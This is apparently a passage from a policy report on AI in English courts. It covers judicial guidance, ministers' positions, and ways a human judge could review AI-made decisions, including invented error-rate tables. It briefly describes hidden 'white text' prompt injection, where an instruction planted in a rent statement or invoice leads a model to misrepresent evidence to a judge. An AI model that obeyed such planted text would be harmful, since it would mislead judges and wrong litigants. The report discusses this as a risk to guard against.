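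Acceptance may depend partly on how much people trust existing judges. Ludwig and colleagues (2024) surveyed 298 members of the German public and 267 Bavarian judges about AI in criminal sentencing. Learning that judges' sentences were unequal made the public more willing to accept AI, but it did not change the judges' views. This finding partly supports the Oxford academics who told Vos that a parent might prefer a machine. It also suggests that a poll taken after a scandal about biased judges could give a different result from one taken before it.

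There is little evidence on the safeguard that Vos mentioned first, an appeal to a human judge. In the nearest British study, on note-taking in social care, Meers and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted AI notes about as much as human ones if a person reviewed them, and less if nobody did. This suggests that human involvement helps, but the result may not apply to appeals, because the reviewer in the study checked the notes routinely, whereas a litigant would have to start an appeal herself. A hearing might help more, since it would let her explain herself before the decision.

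Experience with AI may make people more accepting of it, as Vos expected. In a small American study by Hagan (2024), 15 people tried an AI legal help tool, and their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. But the tool had invented cases and sent people to the wrong places for help, so a court should not treat growing acceptance as evidence that its AI decides well.

Vos warned the Scottish judges of "high levels of dissatisfaction" unless courts introduced machine-made decisions carefully and with consent. This warning fits the British experiments better than his prediction in the same speech that acceptance would rapidly become automatic.

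### What existing evaluations leave out

Sargeant's main finding is that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure efficiency and performance on narrow tasks, but not whether AI helps the people who have the legal problems. She identified 45 tools in use or development, and Jones reported that only seven had any public evaluation data. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people in the UK after an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases. Nor had anyone measured how the effects differed between groups.

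Efficiency figures can also be misleading. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade reported that Microsoft's Copilot saved them time on several tasks, but the department's evaluation found no evidence that overall productivity had improved. Similarly, the courts' move to online self-service, which did not involve AI, was supposed to reduce judges' administrative work, but an official evaluation in 2026 found that it had increased this work.

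### What a County Court trial would have to measure

A pilot could start by having an AI decide real small claims in parallel with district judges, who would not see its answers. Because the AI's decisions would have no legal effect, this stage should not need the legislation that Vos thought necessary, though the court would still have to protect the parties' data.

A second judge should decide each claim separately, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a disagreement between the AI and the first judge was the AI's mistake or an ordinary difference of opinion. If the two judges disagreed in 15% of cases and the AI disagreed with each of them about as often, it would be performing within the normal range. For injury claims, researchers should compare the AI's award with the range that several judges would give.

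The AI should also decide each case twice, once from the papers alone and once with a transcript of the hearing. Comparing the two decisions would show how much a litigant loses when nobody questions her. Reversing the order of the arguments, or rewriting a clumsy defence in better English without changing its facts, would show how much presentation affects the result.

If the AI did well, Parliament could authorise a second stage with real effects. Where both sides agreed, the court would randomly assign the case to the AI or a judge. If people chose for themselves, those who chose AI might have easier cases or more confidence with technology, which would distort the comparison. The researchers would also need to record who refused and how long they then waited. They could test the value of safeguards by giving some people in the AI group a telephone hearing before the decision.

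To measure mistakes, judges should rehear a random sample of cases from both groups. Counting appeals would not be enough, since many people who lose £300 will not appeal even if the decision is wrong. If the rehearings would change 10% of the district judges' decisions and 13% of the AI's, judges would need to rehear about 1,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The County Court holds enough trials for this, but it would be expensive. Checking whether mistakes fell more heavily on tenants, people using paper forms or people without lawyers would take even more cases.

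The researchers should ask winners and losers separately whether they understood the decision and thought it fair, because a good average could hide a large group of angry losers. They should also follow each claim until the money was paid or the last appeal ended, and count all the time judges and staff spent on it. Sargeant warns that internal evaluations tend to be optimistic, so an independent body should run the trial. Before the trial starts, that body should publish the error rate at which the court would stop using the AI.

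## The judiciary's 2026 position that AI may support but not replace judges

On 9 October 2026, three weeks before Vos retired, the judiciary published its official position on its use of AI. Judges may use approved AI tools, but AI may not decide a case or replace a judge's reasoning. The position is a policy, not a law, so Parliament could still authorise the machine-made decisions that Vos predicted. Ministers currently take a similar position, although the courts minister has asked people to imagine AI decisions becoming normal in perhaps ten years.

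### What the statement requires

Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It opens with a commitment to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", subject to strict safeguards and robust testing. AI must also support the administration of justice, protect judges' independence and maintain public confidence. Few people would disagree with those aims, so the detailed rules are more informative.

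The main rule bars AI from determining the outcome of a case. Scottish Legal News reported that AI must also not displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. This second restriction matters more, because a judge's signature alone would satisfy the first. It would stop a district judge from simply signing an AI's finding that a customer was more believable than a builder.

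According to Rose, the responsible judge must also have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. That covers a list of dates as well as a draft paragraph. Taken literally, the rule would require a judge to listen to a whole day's hearing again to verify its transcript. Most judges would presumably check only the passages they rely on. The rule clearly answers Sharp's question about who is responsible for an AI's work, at least for machine-assisted decisions.

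The table applies these rules to the earlier examples. The statement does not discuss those examples, so some of the answers are debatable.

| Use of software | Likely position under the statement |
|---|---|
| AI puts the builder's and customer's messages in date order | Allowed, if the judge checks the result |
| AI lists past awards for similar knee injuries | Allowed, if the judge checks them |
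| AI suggests £850 for the knee and the judge adopts it | Depends on whether the judge worked out her own view |
| AI decides whether the customer agreed to extra work | Barred |
| AI sets the knee award because both sides agreed to that | Barred, since consent is not an exception |
| Fixed-rule software enters default judgment | Outside the statement, which concerns AI |

### Approved tools, pilots and review

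Judges may use only approved tools for judicial work. An approved tool must keep its data in the UK, have the data protection that suppliers offer to large organisations, and have web access switched off. These conditions mainly protect confidential papers. They also stop a model from looking up a litigant online and using material that neither side has seen. However, the tool cannot search the web for recent judgments, so it is better at handling documents than at legal research.

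The conditions do little about the ownership problem that worried Reed and Briggs, because an American company can store data in the UK and still control how its model behaves.

A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, oversees how tools are developed, tested and introduced. The group considers the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead, and judges and officials can raise concerns with it. HMCTS set up its own AI steering group in June 2025, according to the *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2025), a record of a meeting with lawyers' representatives. A tool that HMCTS builds for judges may therefore have to satisfy both groups.

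The judiciary ran pilots before it wrote the statement, starting with lower-risk work. Judges tried AI for:

- summarising, transcribing and analysing documents or hearings
- redacting documents and building chronologies
- writing in more accessible language
- administrative and leadership tasks.

The pilots also covered how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how to handle sensitive material. The judiciary says these lessons shaped the statement. Outsiders would need the tools' error rates to judge whether it drew the right lessons. For example, if a tool left an important fact out of one summary in fifty, a judge might reasonably use it only for files she had already read.

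The Judicial College, which trains judges, offers sessions, guidance and recorded materials on AI. The judiciary will keep its approach under review as the technology develops and as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks or necessary changes.

### Whom the statement binds

The statement is a policy document whose stated purpose is to guide senior judges who work on AI adoption with HMCTS, the Ministry of Justice and the Judicial Office (the staff who support the judiciary). It covers training, pilots, governance, communications and transparency. Its main audience is therefore the people who choose and introduce AI tools, but its rules on checking and approved tools apply to every judge who uses one.

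The statement has less legal force than the Online Procedure Rules or a practice direction. A tenant who discovered that a judge had used an unapproved chatbot probably could not overturn the possession order on that ground alone. She would need to show an ordinary legal error, such as a failure to consider her evidence. The statement would help her argue that the judge had departed from accepted practice.

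The statement also does not bind Parliament, ministers, private arbitrators or the advice and mediation services that people use before going to court. It is less clear whether it applies to the legal advisers who give directions in money claims. They are court staff, but the statement covers tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary", which could include a legal adviser acting in a judge's place.

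*Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026), a post on the HMCTS blog, sets out the agency's own nine AI principles. One is that AI will not make decisions "where it is essential to have human oversight" to administer justice fairly and protect judicial independence, though someone must still decide where oversight is essential. Another is that people should have a proportionate and accessible way to contest an AI system's output.

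O'Reilly also wrote that AI might in future assist with parts of judicial decision-making but would not replace judges in "final determinations". This commitment is narrower than the judiciary's bar on AI exercising discretion. Giving the Bradford tenant another week to reply to her landlord's claim, for example, is an exercise of discretion but not a final determination. The judiciary's bar would therefore reserve that decision for a human, but HMCTS's wording would not clearly do so.

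### Guidance for judges since 2023

The statement complements the judiciary's guidance to individual judges on using AI. In February 2026, *Justice by AI?* (Roe, 2026) still described a relative absence of specific guidance on AI in the English courts, although the judiciary had already published three versions of its guidance. These mostly cover handling chatbots safely, which may explain why a separate policy on adopting the technology seemed necessary.

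A group of judges from different parts of the system wrote the first version of the guidance, published in December 2023, for judges, their clerks and other support staff. Carr, Vos, Birss and the then Senior President of Tribunals, Sir Keith Lindblom, all supported it. Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told* reported that the guidance described generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool" and warned judges to be alert to its risks. Vos supported these cautious rules only six months after he first suggested that AI might take some decisions itself.

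An earlier version of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance* told judges to treat "all AI tools" as capable of making public anything typed into them, until tools designed for the courts became available. The April 2025 version changed this to "all public AI tools" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* explained that judges now had Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a private AI tool. The new wording reflected this alternative to public chatbots for working with case papers.

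The April update also expanded the glossary and the material on misinformation, bias and the quality of training data. It advised judges to tell litigants that they are responsible for any AI-generated material they put before the court, as they are for other evidence.

The third version of the guidance followed on 31 October 2025. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), it expanded the advice on biased training data, hallucinations and confidentiality, and told judges where to report accidental disclosures. The 2023 guidance had already linked to a form for reporting them.

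Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* highlights a new warning about "white text", which is white writing on a white page that a person cannot see but an AI model can read. A landlord could hide a line in a rent statement telling the model to describe the arrears as undisputed. The judge would then get a misleading summary of a document that looked normal. Switching off web access, as the 2026 statement requires, would not prevent this, because the instruction is in the evidence itself.

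### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

Judges do not have to reveal that they used AI because, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft pointed out, they have no duty to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment. Parties may soon face stricter rules. The Civil Justice Council recommended in October 2026 that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

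Judge Christopher McNall chose to disclose his use of AI in *VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 decision of the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber. The dispute was about the disclosure of documents, a procedural question within a larger tax case. McNall used Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

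This is a clear example of a machine-assisted decision. It would probably comply with the 2026 statement, since summarising was one of the uses the judiciary piloted and McNall checked the results. His disclosure also gave the parties a particular reason to check whether a bad summary had led him to misstate their case. They were well placed to notice such a mistake because they had written the submissions themselves.

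McNall explained that he had picked a suitable case. He decided it on the papers, heard no witnesses and did not have to judge anybody's honesty. The decision is therefore a good model for routine procedural disputes, but it does little to show whether a judge could safely rely on an AI summary of the builder's claim. That summary might leave out a seemingly minor detail that settles who is telling the truth.

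### Ministers' plans and trials

The Ministry of Justice published its AI plan for the justice system in July 2025. The law firm Peters & Peters (2025) described it as a cautious blueprint that treats AI as support for human decisions and commits the ministry to judicial independence. The firm noted that the plan gives AI a larger role in tasks further from a judge's decision. This is a sensible way to limit risk, but the way AI sorts information early in a case can still affect what the judge later sees.

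HMCTS's description of its plans has shifted slightly, leaving room for uses of AI that it earlier seemed to exclude. In December 2025 it told lawyers' representatives that it was "explicitly avoiding judicial decision-making applications" and concentrating on processing documents, anonymising judgments, transcription and help with judges' tasks. Six months later O'Reilly wrote that AI might one day assist with parts of judicial decision-making. Both descriptions are short, so HMCTS may not have intended a change of policy.

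On 9 June 2026 the ministry announced AI "legal assistants" for the Crown Court in a press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026). Legal experts and AI developers would build them to help with research and case analysis, and the ministry would test them in tightly controlled settings before any use in court. Judges were also planning to use a tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings. Judges in the immigration and asylum tribunals were trying a transcription tool based on one that probation officers already use.

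The ministry stressed that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making, Scottish Legal News reported. This can only mean that AI will not make the decision, because an assistant that analyses case papers for a judge plays some role in what she decides, as a human researcher would. Andrew Thomas, vice-chair of the Criminal Bar Association, welcomed the announcement but told the Law Society Gazette that there were already plenty of examples of lawyers and judges who "have come unstuck" by relying on AI-drafted documents without checking them.

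None of those projects concerns the County Court. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, spoke more broadly about AI and the courts to City lawyers on 15 September 2026. According to Rose (2026), in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, she feared a "two-tier system" in which the top law firms use advanced AI but appear in a court "stuck in the analogue age". She said the ministry was adopting transcription and case summarisation tools for judges, and asked whether AI could lead people to the right sources of human legal advice. Rose's account gives no indication that Sackman discussed AI making decisions.

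### Whether ministers have ruled out machine-made decisions

Ministers have ruled out AI-made decisions for now, but not permanently. David Lammy, Lord Chancellor at the time, said at London Tech Week in June 2026 that AI was about "augmentation" and could not replace the judiciary. He added that the government was "not in a place where we want AI agents adjudicating", the Law Society Gazette reported. That second remark suggests the position could change, although the first sounds permanent. He was also speaking mainly about criminal justice, where few people want AI to decide anything, so his remarks are weak evidence of the government's view on small civil claims, such as a £373 dispute over a knee injury.

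Sackman had been much more open to the idea at an International Bar Association conference in Toronto in November 2025. The Law Gazette reported that she thought the government must start considering how and when AI should make court decisions. She thought AI would probably not make them within three years but might within ten. She asked herself whether AI could one day calculate damages more accurately than a judge and answered "Possibly", according to Gazette.ie's *British minister wants debate on AI judgments* (2025). On whether it could adjudicate, she said "Technically yes", but the real question was whether it should and "what we might lose" if it did.

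This is close to Vos's position and uses the same example, damages. It did not commit the government to anything, and the ministry's statements in 2026 have been more cautious.

Ministers have also told Parliament that AI policy for judges is a matter for the judges. Sackman gave that answer two weeks after the conference (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025), and Baroness Levitt, a junior justice minister, gave a similar one in December. They are right about how judges use AI in their own work, because a minister who told judges which software to consult could threaten their independence. But whether litigants may give up a human judge is a question for legislation, which ministers normally propose. If ministers leave AI to the judges while the judges wait for legislation, neither will decide which disputes, if any, are suitable for AI to decide.

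### Birss's views on AI

Birss said of AI, "I don't trust it," in a talk to legal regulators about a month before he became Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026. He thought people could use it safely as long as they kept in mind that they did not trust it.

According to Rose, his example was asking AI to summarise a text that the user already knows well. This is a stricter test than the one in the statement, which lets a judge read the summary first and verify it afterwards. It also removes much of the time saved, because a busy judge would gain most from a summary of a file she has not read.

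Birss spoke only briefly about AI replacing judges, saying that if it ever happened, "it would require some proper legislative basis". Vos had made the same point more emphatically. Birss did not say whether he would want such a law or which cases it should cover.

Birss's stated priority as Master of the Rolls is to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses. He thinks a real lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that a chatbot is better than no help, which is what many people had before. He has not extended this reasoning to judges, though someone could argue that an AI's decision is better than none for a person who cannot wait a year. Unlike a chatbot's advice, however, a judgment is binding.

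### Rejection or deferral

Read alone, the statement appears to reject Vos's proposal. It bars AI from determining outcomes, with no exception for small claims, injury damages or parties who give informed consent. The judiciary also did not add "at present" to its statement that AI would not replace judges.

However, the judiciary could not have approved the proposal in a policy document. Vos wanted Parliament to change the law before any court let a machine decide, and Birss agrees that this would need legislation. Until Parliament legislates, both men's views require a bar on AI determining outcomes. Vos could have accepted every rule in the statement and still expected AI to decide routine cases in 15 or 20 years.

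The promise of review is weaker evidence that the statement only postpones a decision on AI judges. Most policies on fast-moving technology include such a promise, and a review could lead to stricter rules if it found that judges relied too heavily on AI summaries. The judiciary has not set a date for considering decisions made by AI or described the evidence that would change its position.

On balance, the statement defers the proposal for AI-made decisions. It settles what judges may do with AI under existing law and leaves Parliament to decide whether AI may replace them, without arguing that machine-made decisions would be wrong in principle. A permanent guarantee of a human judge would have to come from Article 6 or a new Act.

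The deferral may last a long time, because the pilots will show how well AI summarises a small claim or puts the documents in order, not whether it can decide cases. A trial in which AI decided claims in parallel with district judges would probably comply with the statement, since the judges would still determine every outcome. The steering group could consider such a trial without waiting for Parliament.

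## The proposed forms of human review compared

If Parliament ever let AI decide civil claims, it would have to choose how a dissatisfied party could reach a human judge. Vos, Briggs and others have suggested several safeguards, some of which the courts already use for decisions by staff. They differ mainly in who has to act. Safeguards that apply only if the loser complains cost the courts fairly little money but leave most mistakes uncorrected. Requiring a judge to approve every decision could catch more mistakes, but only if the judge has enough time to find them.

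### Who has to act, and when

| Safeguard | Who must act | By when | Main cost | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal under the present rules | Loser | Normally 21 days after the decision | Court fee, perhaps a transcript | Looks for error |
| Fresh decision on request, as with legal advisers | Either party | 7 or 14 days, depending on the type of case | A second decision, by a judge | Starts afresh, at least for charging orders |
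| Review of a decision by Court of Appeal staff | Either party | 7 days after receiving notice | Some of a judge's time | Reviews the decision, usually on paper |
| Approval of every AI output | Judge | Before using it | Judge's time in every case | Looks for error, unless she forms her own view first |
| Use only by agreement | Both parties | Before the AI decides | A longer wait for anyone who refuses | Decides the whole case if either party refuses |
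| Notice that a machine decided | Court | Before or with the decision | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Transfer out of the online system | Party asks, court orders | In practice, before the decision | An application and probably some delay | Decides under the traditional rules |

Telling people that a machine decided their case does not correct anything, but it costs almost nothing, and without it they can't sensibly choose whether to ask for a judge. European Union law goes further. Vos told the Scottish judges that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect their legal position. The EU's AI Act also requires that people can effectively oversee AI used in justice systems. In Sydney, Vos pointed out that the Act does not stop machines from advising judges. Neither rule, as he quoted it, sets how long a judge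 must spend on each case, so a quick signature might be enough to comply.

The Ministry of Justice's *Part 52* offers a useful precedent because it limits what the Court of Appeal's own staff can decide. Qualified lawyers on the staff can deal with incidental matters and with questions on which the parties do not substantially disagree, and they can dismiss an appeal if a party has broken the rules. But they cannot decide whether to grant permission to appeal. A court with thousands of appeals against AI decisions would be tempted to let AI filter them, which would give AI a power that the court's own lawyers do not have.

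### How a civil appeal works now

Suppose a district judge believes the builder and orders his customer to pay £600 for extra cupboards. The customer needs permission to appeal. She can ask the district judge at the hearing or apply to the appeal court, in this case normally a circuit judge, a more senior judge in the County Court. Under Part 52 she must show "a real prospect of success" or some other compelling reason for an appeal.

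The circuit judge would normally decide this on the papers. If the judge decides against the customer, she has seven days to ask for a hearing, although some senior judges can refuse one if they think her application is "totally without merit".

The time limit is 21 days from the date of the decision, unless the district judge sets a different one. Only the court can extend it, so the builder cannot agree to give her longer. Appealing does not suspend the order, so she must pay the £600 in the meantime unless a judge says otherwise.

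An appeal also costs money. Shelter's *Appeals against a possession order* warns tenants that there is usually a court fee, plus the cost of documents such as a hearing transcript. The government guide *Appeal to the Court of Appeal Civil Division* (2024) gave an application fee of £626, which is more than the whole sum in the customer's dispute. Her appeal to a circuit judge would have its own fee. People on low incomes can get help with Court of Appeal fees, and a court can order a transcript at public expense if the person could not otherwise afford it and justice requires one.

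Even with permission, the customer would not normally get a second trial. The appeal court reviews the first decision and changes it only if it was "wrong", or "unjust" because of a serious irregularity. It does not usually hear witnesses or accept new evidence. If nobody mentioned at the trial that her sister had overheard the conversation about the cupboards, the court probably would not accept the sister's evidence on appeal. A further appeal would have to go to the Court of Appeal and normally raise an important point of principle or practice, which this dispute is unlikely to do.

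### How much "an appeal to a human judge" could mean

These limits are reasonable after a trial because a judge has already heard both sides. Appeal judges are slow to disturb findings about who told the truth, partly because only the trial judge saw the witnesses. An AI that decided from uploaded documents would not have seen any witnesses, so there would be much less reason to defer to it.

The present rules do not quite fit AI decisions, because they require permission to appeal against the decision of "a judge in the County Court", and an AI model is not a judge. Somebody would have to write new rules, which could give the customer either of two very different rights.

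The rule-makers might extend Part 52 to decisions made by AI. If the AI found for the builder on 1 March, the customer would have until 22 March to pay a fee and explain in writing why the AI was probably wrong. A judge could refuse permission to appeal without meeting her, so she might lose £600 without any human hearing her.

Or they could let her click a button within 21 days of reading the decision, for free and without giving reasons. A district judge would then hear both sides, and her sister, as if the AI had never decided the case.

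Either of these is "an appeal to a human judge", and Vos never specified which he meant. Lord Sales's suggestion that an AI could decide first and a court could review the result also depends on the kind of review. If the human court is supposed to provide the independent tribunal that Article 6 guarantees, it is hard to see how it could do so while refusing to reconsider the facts.

The rule-makers could provide the more generous right through Part 52, which already allows a practice direction to replace review with rehearing for a whole category of appeals. But a later Master of the Rolls could withdraw that practice direction without a vote in Parliament. If Parliament thinks the right to a rehearing makes AI decisions acceptable, it should put that right in the Act.

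### The reasons and records a reviewing judge would need

A judge who starts afresh mainly needs the evidence. A judge who looks for error needs a good record of what the AI did, because the loser has to identify the mistake. For the cupboards claim, that record would have to include:

- everything each side uploaded, in its original form, and whether the AI managed to read it
- the questions the AI asked and the full answers, including a recording of any telephone interview
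- the AI's findings of fact, kept apart from its statement of the law, with a link from each finding to the message or photograph that supports it
- the exact version of the model, its instructions, and any other answers it produced for the same case.

An AI's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the links to the evidence would let a judge open the text message and check whether the customer agreed to pay. The answers from other runs would show whether the model had found for the customer on one run and the builder on another.

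The test of "serious irregularity" would need some thought for AI decisions. It covers a human judge's refusal to let one side speak, for example, and for an AI it might cover a file that failed to load or a hidden instruction in the builder's invoice. The customer could not discover either from a well-written judgment, so the court would have to give her the record without being asked. This should be cheaper than a transcript of a hearing, since the software could save the record automatically.

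### How well people catch AI's mistakes

The most relevant experiment concerns default judgments in Los Angeles, where court staff check a debt buyer's documents before the court gives judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that checks these documents against seven legal requirements and cites the passages it relies on. They then asked 66 law students to review real files, some with the tool and some without.

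The students with the tool were correct about 6% more often on the average requirement, and they were 26% faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they also accepted some that students without it had avoided. The gain was least certain for the worst defects, which should have prevented judgment. Students with the tool caught 82% of these and the others caught 73%, but the sample contained only 11 such defects, so the difference was a single case.

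The researchers also checked a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment made to the real court. They found six with defects of this kind, and the court had granted all six. The court's lawyers spend an average of about four minutes on a case, and the files average 55 pages. The students had up to ten minutes, a checklist and 80 minutes of training, so time and a checklist may matter more than AI does. The students were also taking part in a study for one afternoon, whereas a district judge would be approving AI decisions every week.

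The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The extra effort would be an acute problem in courts, because a judge can sign an AI's draft if she agrees with it but has to write her own judgment if she doesn't.

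Experts have this difficulty too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either human or AI-made. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the lable said AI than if it said human. The label made no clear difference when the score was too generous. If judges behaved the same way, they would be worst at correcting AI awards that were too low, which would hurt the injured driver more than the insurer. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume the value of human oversight instead of testing it.

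A judge who reviews an AI's decision may be influenced by the figure it proposes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A judge who sees that the AI valued a knee injury at £700 may settle on £750 when she would otherwise have awarded £1,000. According to the review, computer-generated risk scores had only modest effects on judges' decisions, but a score is easier to set aside than a complete, well-argued draft.

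Human judges have already missed AI errors. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* mentions federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings after litigants objected, and it attributes the mistakes to over-reliance on automated systems. The parties caught the errors in those cases, but two litigants in person in a dispute about cupboards might not notice a false statement of law.

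The largest trial with judges had better results, though it did not measure how many AI mistakes they caught. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges an AI assistant. Districts where a typical share of judges had both the assistant and training tailored to it resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals are weak evidence of fewer mistakes. The more useful lesson comes from the training, which moved judges towards tasks such as improving text and away from open legal questions, where the answers are harder to check.

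A human reviewer may reassure the public whether or not the review is any good. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm were less fair than those by a human, but this gap disappeared if a human had the final say, even when the human barely looked at the algorithm's recommendation. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants and only partial in some other groups. This is worrying because a court could gain public confidence by having a human sign off on decisions, and then have little reason to fund a more careful review.

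### How often people challenge decisions

An appeal or a fresh decision on request works only if people ask for it. The official court statistics do not count requests to reconsider legal advisers' decisions, so the English evidence is indirect. Defendants contest about 14% of County Court claims. They get fewer than 9% of registered judgments set aside, though others may apply unsuccessfully. Tens of thousands of claims are also dormant in the Official Injury Claim portal after an insurer denied liability.

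The figure is lower still in Los Angeles, where earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues found that 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond.

People who ignore a debt claim differ from people who would receive an AI decision. People who had agreed to use the AI and uploaded their evidence would know about the case, and might be more willing to challenge the result. But they would also have chosen the AI because it was quick, and might rather lose £300 than spend another evening on the case. An assumption that one in ten wronged people would ask for review is therefore plausible but very uncertain.

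### An invented example with 10,000 decisions

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 small claims and gets 400 (4%) wrong. If one in ten of the people wronged asks for review, judges see 40 of the mistakes. If they correct 36 (90%) of those, the other 364 mistakes stand.

If a judge has to approve every decision and catches half of the 400 mistakes, she corrects 200 and the other 200 stand. The table shows some other possibilities.

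| Form of review | Mistakes put right | Mistakes that stand |
|---|---|---|
| On request; one in ten of those wronged asks | 36 | 364 |
| The same, but half of them fail to get permission | 18 | 382 |
| On request; half of those wronged ask | 180 | 220 |
| Judge approves every decision and catches half of the mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Judge approves every decision and catches one in ten | 40 | 360 |
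| Judge catches half, then one in ten of the others wronged asks | 218 | 182 |

Approval by a judge is much better than review on request if the judge catches half of the mistakes, but hardly better if she catches one in ten. The hurried judge Vos describes, with 1,000 decisions to approve, might well be closer to one in ten. About 56% of the people wronged would have to request a review for that system to match a judge who catches half of the mistakes.

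Careful approval would also require a lot of judges' time. At ten minutes each, 10,000 approvals would take nearly 1,700 hours. Review on request could take less time, but people who rightly lost would ask for it too. If one in ten of them did, judges would have to rehear 1,000 cases to correct 36 mistakes.

These totals assume, too generously, that judges never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the approving judge wrongly changed 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions in the example, she would create 192 new mistakes, nearly as many as she corrected. In the Los Angeles study, law students who had the AI tool wrongly rejected 9% of the cases that had no serious defect.

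Fresh decisions on request have the same problem. If judges reheard 960 correct decisions and got 5% of them wrong, they would create 48 new mistakes, more than the 36 they corrected. This is a serious argument for limiting review to clear errors when the AI is very accurate and the question has a fairly objective answer, such as the total of a rent account. The argument is much weaker when the parties dispute what they said to each other, because a judge who only reads the AI's reasons is unlikely to find the mistake, and a hearing may bring out evidence that the AI never had.

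### What a stronger design would need

People wronged by an AI decision would first need an easy way to ask for a judge. Briggs's plan to let parties, without needing permission, have a judge retake a case officer's decision would be a good model. Making the request free would go further. HMCTS promises in its AI principles a "proportionate and accessible" way to contest an AI system's output, but that does not rule out a fee. For a £300 claim, even a small fee would deter some of the people the review is meant to protect.

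No judge or minister in England and Wales seems to have proposed random audits of AI decisions or a duty to publish their error rates. The nearest proposals are more general. The judiciary has promised "robust testing", Vos thinks courts would need tested models, and Briggs has called for openness about how far AI is replacing judges. A court could keep the promise of testing by testing an AI before launch, without ever checking how it performed on real claims.

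An audit would find mistakes that nobody had complained about. In the invented example, judges could choose 500 of the 10,000 decisions at random and decide them afresh. They would expect to find about 20 mistakes, and could estimate that the true error rate was between 2% and 6%. They would directly correct fewer mistakes than review on request, but the court would learn that hundreds more probably existed. Without the audit, the court would see only 36 successful challenges and might conclude that the AI was wrong less than 0.4% of the time.

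The Los Angeles researchers show that this is practical. They had three trained assistants check each of 188 default judgments that the court had already granted, and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment. A team could audit the County Court's default judgments in the same way now, without waiting for AI judges. It would probably need to contact some defendants, because the file of an undefended claim may contain little evidence.

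Approval by judges needs testing too. A court could copy the education experiment by slipping practice cases with known mistakes into a judge's queue and counting how many of the mistakes she caught. The cases would be fictional, so no litigant would be harmed if she missed one. If judges caught only one in ten, the court should stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

Judges might do better if they wrote down a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. In simulated criminal cases, wrong AI advice did more harm when people received it before making up their own minds. Writing an answer first would lose much of the time the AI saves, so it might suit a random sample of cases, or those where a mistake would be most damaging. The National Center for State Courts, an American body whose framework the R Street paper reproduces, also matches human involvement to risk. It requires human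 review and a final human decision for uses that may affect a person's rights, and rules out using AI for automated decisions about imprisonment, family relations or health.

Finally, if an audit found a repeated mistake, there would have to be a way to correct the decisions it affected. If the AI had misread the date on one company's invoices, hundreds of customers might have lost for the same reason, and by the time of the audit most would have long missed the 21-day limit for an appeal. Under the present rules, each of them would have to apply for more time. Parliament could instead let the court reopen every affected decision itself. This is easier with AI decisions than with human ones because the court could search the records for the same error.
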